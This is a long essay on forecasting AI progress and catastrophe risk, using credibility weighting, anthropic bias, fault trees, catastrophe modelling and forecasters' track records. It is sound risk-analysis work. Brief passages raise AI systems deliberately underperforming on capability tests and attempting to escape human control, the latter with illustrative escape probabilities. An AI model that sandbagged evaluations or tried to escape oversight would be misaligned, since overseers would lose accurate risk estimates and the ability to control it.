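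In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the break in the loss figures. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

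If gw is right that the fast months released a backlog from the slow years, a forecaster should average over both periods. The two slopes give an average fall of roughly 0.045 a year since 2022, about twice the earlier pace. A forecaster who used the recursion with a high Z would instead expect the fast pace to continue.

The acceleration at Anthropic also has a possible explanation besides AI helping with research. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same change arriving later. This explanation fits less well with METR's view that AI assistance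 now explains most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in April 2026. Three of its four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Two straight lines fitted the data best overall, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep, but several other curves also fitted the individual measures well.

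A single break of this kind calls for a new start date rather than a permanently higher Z. The forecaster would discard the slope from before the break, or keep it only as a weak base rate, and give all the years since the break equal weight. The recursion, which gradually reduces the weight on older data, suits a rate that changes a little every year. In driverless cars, too, a new software version seemed to matter more than a new city, so data from an old version could be less relevant than their recent date suggests.

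### Why random drift can't represent feedback

If AI is speeding up AI research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the forecaster should expect the pace of progress to rise. Neither a single break nor random drift describes this process well. Random drift is as likely to slow progress as to speed it up, so a forecaster who assumes it would use the current estimate of the pace for every future year, with a range that widens over time.

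Suppose the pace doubles every year and the forecaster applies the recursion to its logarithm. With Z at 0.62, the forecast for the next year soon settles at about a third of the true pace and stays there. With Z at 0.27, it settles at about a thirteenth. Even with Z at 1, it would be half the true pace. The forecaster could estimate the yearly growth in the pace as a second quantity and let it drift as well, but that would require several years of data on changes in pace, and so far there is about one.

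The better evidence about feedback is causal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic and works backwards to the increase in research labor this would require. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or a factor of about four to nine.

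Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. This estimate is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Whether faster progress compounds depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In an invented example, progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the next doubling of the pace requires as much progress as two years at the old pace produced. That doubling takes one year. Three cases that look the same today differ in how much progress the later doublings require. If each requires the same amount, they take six months, then three months, and so on, and the pace grows without limit within two years. If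 each requires twice as much as the last, each takes one year. If each requires four times as much, they take two years, then four, and the acceleration fades.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. So older years deserve less weight than they did, but most of the weight they lose goes to a causal argument. Nobody has measured that argument's error, because there has been only about a year of faster progress to test it against.

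A forecaster can decide in advance what evidence would make the earlier years without success irrelevant. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. That may happen soon, since Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal data that its model Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

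## AI catastrophe: rare events with no observed cases

Davidson's model counts each year without AGI as a failed attempt. A forecaster can count years without an AI catastrophe in much the same way, and use the credibility formula to calculate how much each one should lower the estimated risk.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose catastrophes happen at a constant yearly rate that differs from one technology to another. Let the prior for this rate be a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers, with parameters *a* and K. Its mean is *a*/K. If the number of catastrophes follows a Poisson distribution, the credibility formula is exact, and the estimate after *x* catastrophes in *n* years is

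(*a* + *x*)/(K + *n*) = Z × (*x*/*n*) + (1 − Z) × (*a*/K), where Z = *n*/(*n* + K)

With no observed catastrophes, the first term is zero, so the estimate is the prior mean multiplied by 1 − Z. The table uses an invented prior mean of 0.1% a year.

| K | Standard deviation of rates across technologies | Z after ten years | Estimate after ten clean years | Estimate after one catastrophe in ten years |
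|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.099% | 0.20% |
| 50 years | 0.45% | 0.17 | 0.083% | 1.75% |

Ten years without a catastrophe hardly change the estimate in either row. When K is 50, most technologies are nearly harmless and a few are very dangerous, so a single catastrophe would raise the estimate more than seventeenfold. Ten years without one are much weaker evidence, because even dangerous technologies often go that long without a catastrophe. A technology with a rate of 5% a year has a 61% chance of doing so.

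The ten years may also warrant less than full weight. The Bühlmann–Straub model weights data by exposure, and a year in which AI systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe adds no exposure. If only the last two years count, the estimate with K = 50 is 0.096% instead of 0.083%.

### Survivors always see a clean record

Extinction adds a selection problem because only survivors can examine the record. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this problem in the particle collider's safety case. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that it leads people who rely on observed frequencies to systematically underestimate the rate of disasters that leave no observers.

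If a disaster struck 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets and killed everyone on 450 of them, 550 planets would still have survivors, and 50 of those would have a disaster in their past. Survivors who estimated the chance of a disaster from these 550 histories would get 9%, when it was really 50%. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to define an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", which measures the size of this bias. Inferences from the past become unreliable once the parameter exceeds 1 and nearly useless when it is far higher.

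Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that survivorship biases the historical record. Whether it does depends largely on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. If the extinction rate is λ a year, the chance of surviving *n* years is e^(−λ*n*). A forecaster who takes survival for granted learns nothing about λ from a record without extinctions, since every survivor has such a record whatever λ is. Because survival is more likely when λ is low, a forecaster who counts it as evidence multiplies the prior by e^(−λ*n*), as in the ordinary calculation for *n* years without an event.

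The dispute makes little difference to AI, because ten years without a catastrophe are such weak evidence. If the catastrophe in the table is extinction, a forecaster who takes survival for granted stays at 0.1%, and one who counts it as evidence moves to 0.099% or 0.083%, depending on K. The dispute matters far more for natural disasters. With K = 1,000, surviving for 200,000 years would lower the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.0005% a year if survival counts as evidence, and would leave it unchanged otherwise.

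Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrects for the fact that no one would survive a doomsday to observe it, but the correction relies on a bound on the frequency of natural catastrophes, which does not apply to a danger as new as AI. An AI disaster that killed a million people would leave plenty of witnesses, so the absence of one so far can be treated as evidence without such a correction.

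### Quiet years can look like accuracy

Several years without a large loss can also make a case's own record look more accurate than it is. Boor warned of this, using the example of a business that occasionally has a very large claim.

Suppose the business's claims cost 45% of its premiums in an ordinary year and 125% in one year out of eight. The long-run average is 55%, which is also the industry rate. The business has a 59% chance of getting through any four years without a 125% year. In those four years, its own average of 45% matches every year's result, while the industry rate is 10 percentage points too high. With errors of 0 and 10 points, and a difference of 10 points between the two estimates, Boor's formula gives the business's own record a weight of 1, although the correct weight is 0 because the industry rate equals the long-run average.

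Besides pooling many similar businesses, Boor suggests testing the record against claims below a certain size and adding an industry-wide allowance for larger ones.

Someone who has predicted every year that no AI catastrophe would occur has a perfect record so far, and someone who has given it a 5% chance every year has a slightly worse one. These records are weak evidence of who is right. Boor's remedies don't help much, because both require other cases that include some large losses.

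### The scale can matter more than the weight

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% on an outside view and 10% on an inside view, and the inside view gets a weight of 0.3. Averaging the probabilities with these weights gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.01%, or about 3%.

The forecaster could instead average the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. The log-odds are −2.20 for the inside view and −9.21 for the outside view. Their weighted average is −7.11, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.08%. The two answers differ by a factor of 37 even though the estimates and the weight are the same.

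| Weight on the inside view | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 5.2% |

Someone averaging log-odds would need a weight of about 0.82 to reach 3%. Two people could therefore argue about whether Z should be 0.3 or 0.5 without noticing a much larger disagreement over whether to average probabilities or log-odds.

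Because the credibility formula minimizes squared error, the choice of scale determines which mistakes count most. Mistaking a risk of 0.01% for 1% is about as bad as mistaking 50% for 51% on the probability scale, but about as bad as mistaking 50% for 99% on the log-odds scale.

Boor defends squaring the errors on practical grounds. If a premium is right in 19 years out of 20 but threatens to bankrupt the insurer in the other, that year deserves more than a twentieth of the attention. He is less sure about adding weighted estimates, and knows of no general reason why another form, such as multiplying powers of the two estimates, wouldn't be better. In the example, raising the inside view to the power of 0.3 and the outside view to the power of 0.7, then multiplying the results, gives 0.08%, the same as averaging log-odds.

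The probability scale suits decisions in which the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. It prevents an expected loss of $3 billion if the risk is 3%, but only about $80 million if the risk is 0.08%. If the weight of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the inside view is right, as in a mixture, then 3% is the probability of catastrophe.

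The log-odds scale suits questions about orders of magnitude, such as ranking risks that differ by factors of thousands. It also suits cases where both views are noisy measurements of one risk and their errors tend to be factors rather than fixed amounts. But the result is the center of a range, and spending decisions depend on the average probability across that range. If the 0.08% figure is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the log-odds follow a bell curve, the average probability is about 0.85%. This is about ten times the central estimate because the high values raise the average far more than the low values reduce it. A forecaster who uses the central estimate in a cost–benefit calculation will therefore understate the risk.

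### A hundred million forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker could not use forecasters' track records on other questions to choose between estimates of 1% and one in a million, because no realistic record would be long enough.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. F would need about a trillion on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1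 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't).

The calculation starts from G's lower limit of 1%, called ε. F and G follow different rules only for a fraction ε of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε on the logarithmic score and ε² on the Brier score, so its average advantage across all events is roughly ε² and ε³ respectively. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the standard error of the average over N forecasts is √(0.1/N). This must be much smaller than the advantage for the advantage to stand out from luck, so N must be around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

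Most of this number comes from having F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and the luck on those questions would cancel. On the other 1%, F's advantage on the logarithmic score has a mean and a variance of about ε/4 each. F would then need only about 1,080 questions about events with true chances below 1%, from 1.645²/(ε/4), which means about 108,000 questions in all. On the Brier score, about 810 of the rare events would be enough. A tournament that asked only about unlikely events could plausibly show that G forecasts them worse than F.

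Counting outcomes can also reveal large overestimates. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, since there would be only a 5% chance of that result if they were right. Confirming that the events each have a one-in-a-million chance would take about three million of them.

These replies weaken the claim that nobody could detect such overestimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill on other questions carries over to extinction by AI. An excellent record on elections would give nobody a reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. A record on a thousand questions about unlikely bankruptcies and election upsets would have the same weakness as evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by AI.

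They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who wrongly says 0%. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind does best by reporting its mean, although the median may be closer to what people ordinarily call a belief. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 30% chance that it is 10% should report about 3%, while the median is 0.01%. The mean is still the right figure for decisions about prevention, because the expected loss depends on it.

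A reader objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but that is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

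### Splitting the risk into steps

Engineers routinely estimate the chance of disasters they have never observed. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to confirm, from the flight record alone and with 95% confidence, that a plane meets this standard.

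The alternative is to split the disaster into smaller events and estimate each of them. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies an American study of nuclear reactors published in 1975 as the first to use this method on a large scale. A component may fail often enough for engineers to know its base rate even if the whole reactor has never failed.

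Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI. They calculate risk by multiplying how often a chain of events begins, the chance that it runs to completion, and the harm if it does. They first estimate a baseline for each quantity in a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how much each quantity would change if the people causing the harm had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty.

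A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It takes its baselines from historical frequencies and case studies published by government agencies, police forces, security companies and the specialist press. Much of the data covers the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. As late as May 2024, a leading model, GPT-4o, could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks the report uses to measure AI's hacking ability.

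One expert reviewed each baseline. To test these reviews, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but noticing a planted error is easier than showing that the other nine estimates were right.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. This result isn't representative of cyberattacks in general, because the researchers left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

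Multiplying the probabilities of steps is also risky when the steps share a cause. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. Now suppose the AI system is equally likely to be very capable, which makes every step 90% likely, or fairly weak, which makes every step 10% likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30%.

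In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give a realistic example of a shared cause. Tests may fail to reveal everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either would make every model that relies on those tests understate the risk, and Murray and colleagues expect this to outweigh any other single uncertainty. Their models also leave out paths to disaster that nobody thought to include, and probably understate the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

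### Why loss of control has no baseline

Criminals broke into computers before AI could help them, so researchers can measure cyberattacks without AI and estimate how much AI adds. This method doesn't work the same way when the danger is losing control of the AI itself. According to the methodology paper, these scenarios have no baseline. Without AI there is nothing to lose control of, so the rate is zero by definition, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

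Some steps in such a scenario may still have base rates. Suppose that security teams miss 20% of intrusions and later fail to contain 10% of those they missed. These figures are invented, but a forecaster could look for real ones. If the chance that an AI system makes a serious attempt to escape control is between 0.1% and 50%, then the chance of a successful escape is between 0.002% and 1%. The highest estimate is still 500 times the lowest, as it was for the attempt alone. Records of human intruders also might not apply to an AI system. But by splitting the risk into steps, the forecaster can see where the disagreement lies, which isn't possible with a single overall estimate.

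Even for cyberattacks, researchers are losing their baselines. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find as people use AI in less obvious ways. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and compare how well they do with and without AI.

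Engineers who use fault trees assume they can list the ways a system might fail. This assumption works for reactors and aircraft, which people design part by part. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that developers have no comparable blueprint for an advanced AI model, because its inner workings come from training. They also found that all five high-risk industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They recommend the same for AI, but current models are too opaque for strong guarantees.

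### Simulating what has never happened

Insurers also use *catastrophe modeling* for disasters outside their records. They simulate events such as earthquakes and hurricanes from the physical processes behind them. *Forecasting What Has Never Happened* (Nguyen and Orfanos, 2026), a Society of Actuaries essay, contrasts this with credibility theory, which interpolates because it produces a weighted average of past results. A catastrophe model can extrapolate to a storm stronger than any on record if physics allows one.

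Their main examples are AI weather models, which learn from past weather much as a forecaster learns from a reference class. In one experiment, researchers removed every storm of category 3 or above from a model's training data, and the model failed to forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms only from the Atlantic, the model forecast Atlantic category 5 storms much better, because it had learned the pattern from the Pacific. The models could transfer a pattern between regions but couldn't forecast storms stronger than any in their training data.

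Nguyen and Orfanos attribute AI models' underestimates of extremes partly to squared error, which penalizes large mistakes heavily and so teaches a model to predict near the middle of the range. Four AI models correctly forecast the overall structure and timing of Storm Ciarán, which hit western Europe in November 2023, but all of them underestimated its strongest winds. Underestimating wind speed by 10% can mean underestimating damage by 27%, because damage grows roughly with the cube of the speed. Cautious predictions suit an actuary who uses the credibility formula to estimate an average accident rate, but they are unsuitable for estimating the worst loss in 200 years.

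A weather model can predict events that are not in its data because it uses the equations of physics, which scientists have tested on many ordinary days. An AI catastrophe model has to rely on arguments about superintelligent AI for the same purpose, and those arguments have not passed similar tests.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating AI catastrophes with a method borrowed from terrorism insurance. The American government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one group would write similarly detailed stories, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would add these estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, publish the result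 and commission another story.

The paper compares this with relying on history alone. If N events happened in T years, the estimated yearly rate is N/T, which is zero when nothing has happened. The variance of that estimate is usually calculated as the rate divided by T, so it is also zero, as if the analyst were certain of the rate. Underwriters who gave a scenario a one in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion would instead add $50 million a year to the expected loss.

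Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the expected loss. But they measure this error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk, so the proof can't show that the underwriters are right. They acknowledge that no one can check an imagined loss against reality, and they allow for random errors that average zero. But a vivid story could easily make everyone who reads it overestimate the danger, and more stories wouldn't cancel that error. In the terrorism exercise, underwriters mainly estimate the size of the losses. They have much more practice at pricing damaged buildings than at judging how likely an unprecedented event is.

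An insurer could combine the two methods by using the underwriters' probability as the prior mean and updating it with each year's record. If the underwriters estimated 0.1% a year and K were 1,000, their judgment would still have 99% of the weight after ten years without a catastrophe.

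## Track records as a source of weights

Many people have track records in forecasting AI progress and other subjects, though nobody has one for AI catastrophes. Their scored forecasts could supply the errors that Boor's formula requires. Most tests of reference classes come from politics and business, where outcomes are known quickly.

### An hour of training

The best-known experiment is the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The project's leaders, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly picked some volunteers to take a course of about an hour on looking for comparison classes and base rates, averaging several estimates and watching for common biases.

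Trained volunteers did better than untrained volunteers in all four years. Their average Brier score was 6 to 12% lower, and lower scores are better. In the second year, for example, the average was 0.34 for trained volunteers and 0.39 for untrained ones, on an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.

Comparison classes were only one part of the course that the experiment tested, though. In the first year, another group took a different course, which taught them to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases. That approach is closer to an inside view, and it lowered scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the course that included comparison classes. The project then merged the two courses, so their separate effects can't be measured in later years.

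In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Explanations that used comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all the marked explanations. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that no other principle had a significant positive correlation with success. But the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have done so when a good one was easy to find. Such questions may also be easier to forecast well.

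The project produced enough data to calculate one credibility factor. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65. Suppose each forecaster has a constant level of skill, which each year's score measures with independent noise. The correlation between two years is then *w*/(*w* + *v*), where *w* is the variance of skill and *v* is the variance of the noise. This is also the formula for Z with one year of data, so a forecaster's own record gets a weight of 0.65 and the average forecaster's gets 0.35. Someone who scored 20% better than average in one year should score about 13% better than average in the next.

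The true weight is probably somewhat lower than 0.65. The project put its best forecasters on teams together, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, so some of the persistence came from the teams. The weight also applies only to a person's record and doesn't measure how far that person should trust a base rate.

Kokotajlo also pointed to an earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, in which simple algorithms beat every group of experts. He counted this as strong evidence for the outside view, but some of the algorithms only extended a trend, which his later essay listed as a separate method. He warned that the Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about events less than a year away, and that its organizers chose questions whose reasonable answers fell between 10% and 90%. He still thought the project's lessons were general enough to follow, because people who were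 accurate on some political questions tended to be accurate on very different ones.

### Past projects, investments and films

In April 2005, the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting for public works. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, it based this decision on a study of how inaccurate demand forecasts had been. Such a study can show that planners' forecasts need correcting, but measuring the accuracy of the corrected forecasts requires comparing them with the results of later projects.

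Suppose past projects exceeded their budgets by 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points (both figures are invented). The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.16 + 0.16. Adding 40% to each new budget removes the bias and halves the squared error, if new projects resemble the old ones and promoters don't start submitting lower budgets to offset the correction. This gain comes from correcting a consistent bias, so it wouldn't carry over to a field where nobody knows which way forecasts are biased.

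Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests on business forecasts. In the first, on private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In the second, on film revenues, a method they call *similarity-based forecasting* produced better forecasts than regression models. According to McKinsey Quarterly, film executives often build a detailed case from the specifics of a project and look at other data only after forming an impression.

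In the method that Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) explain in *Deciding How to Decide*, several people rate how similar the new case is to each past case, and a simple statistical procedure combines their ratings into a forecast. Suppose the raters give a new film a similarity of 8 out of 10 to one that earned $100 million and 4 out of 10 to one that earned $40 million. If the weights are proportional to the ratings, the forecast is (8 × 100 + 4 × 40)/12, or $80 million. This is close to the rule that Billot and colleagues derived, with people's ratings supplying the similarities that the theorem left unspecified.

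Both tests mainly compared different ways of using past cases. They are good evidence for using many cases instead of a few memorable ones, and some evidence for weighting cases by similarity. They don't measure how much weight a detailed causal argument should get relative to past cases, which AI forecasters have to decide.

Courtney and colleagues recommend ordinary financial models when managers understand what causes success and can predict the outcome, and past cases when managers can do neither. For example, they suggest that McDonald's could prepare for a backlash over obesity by studying the gaming, tobacco and firearms industries. This agrees with the credibility formula, which gives the base rate more weight when the inside view is less accurate. But the formula also gives the base rate less weight when the past cases vary widely, and the situations managers understand least may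 well have the least comparable cases.

### Telling a language model to start from the base rate

People who learn about base rates may also become more careful in other ways. Language models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can change one instruction and keep everything else the same. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended.

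One prompt required the model to give the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust that base rate for the particular case, which is essentially Kahneman's procedure. Others required a frequency out of 100 similar cases, several reference classes, or Bayesian reasoning. The table shows how each prompt changed the Brier score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the simpler analysis, the main one allowed for differences between questions and between models.

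| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency out of 100 | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 points |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 13.9 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 points |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the base-rate prompt improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 7%, similar to the effect of an hour's training on people. The improvement could be due to chance, because it was statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which treats four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence. Asking for multiple reference classes had no significant effect in either analysis.

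The damage from the Bayesian prompt was significant in both. This is odd, because its instruction to begin with a prior and update it on specific information was almost the same as the base-rate prompt's. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

The spread of the forecasts supports this explanation. If a prompt scatters forecasts more widely without making them better at separating events that happen from events that don't, the Brier score rises by about as much as the variance of the forecasts does. The standard deviation was 0.185 with the plain request and 0.250 with the Bayesian prompt, so the variance rose by about 0.028. The score rose by 0.025 or 0.030, depending on the analysis. The models moved further from 50%, but nearly all of the extra movement seems to have been noise, because they were instructed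 to update and had no good way to decide how far.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added two reasoning models. None of the combinations reliably improved accuracy. Combining the base-rate prompt with an instruction to think step by step made no difference to accuracy in the main analysis.

All of these models date from 2024. AI systems have since probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark that supplied the questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). One of these systems searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts.

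*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of about 80 outside sources and the forecasting site Metaculus's own results, describes another improvement, *Platt scaling*. It multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another, with both numbers estimated from past questions. In one study, this lowered the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The multiplier works much like Z, since a value below 1 makes forecasts less extreme. Here the track record supplies a weight because the system answers many questions of the same kind and their outcomes are soon known.

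### Four questions about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of them concerned AI: three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the average probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
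|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These figures are enough to calculate a weight, if each group counts as a single forecaster in a mixture. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in favor of the experts by the ratio for each question. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so if the groups start with equal weights and the questions are independent, the experts end up with 98% of the weight.

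But the questions aren't independent, because someone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models would probably have been wrong about all four. If the four together carry only as much information as one typical question, the odds rise by a factor of 2.8 and the experts get 74% of the weight. The right figure is presumably between 74% and 98%, and finding it would require estimating how strongly errors on different AI questions are correlated.

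The superforecasters were closer than the experts on the tournament's climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

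For these two questions, Boor's formula can use actual errors. On a log10 scale, the average squared error is 1.16 for the superforecasters and 1.64 for the experts, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.043. The weight on the experts is therefore

(1.16 − 1.64 + 0.043)/(2 × 0.043) ≈ −5

Boor's rule for negative weights assigns all the weight to the superforecasters rather than the experts. The result is this extreme because the two groups made almost the same errors, so a small difference in accuracy determines the entire weighting. Two questions are far too few to make this weighting reliable. The calculation mostly shows how little independent information a second group adds when both groups were too optimistic in the same way.

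Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Weights based on a single overall score would therefore be nearly equal, even though the experts did better on AI and worse on these two climate questions. A forecaster who wants to weight people by their record has to decide which past questions count as similar to the new one, which is the reference class problem again.

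The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. Choosing the right weights for experts and superforecasters may matter less than combining many people's forecasts.

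### Eighteen months of surprises

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months, when AI progress sped up, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

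Todd's formal forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

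Not all forecasts were too low. Most people correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd's explanation of his early errors amounts to a choice of weight. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, which gave the recent trend a weight of about 0.5. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so a weight of 1 would have done better. That doesn't show that 0.5 was unreasonable at the time, because one outcome can't show how often such trends last.

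How accurate company leaders appear depends on which of their predictions someone collects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five and graded only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, who had predicted that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, become smarter than any human or join the workforce as agents. Five prominent predictions are a poor sample. The ledger also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd measures the delay, which is more useful for correcting the next prediction.

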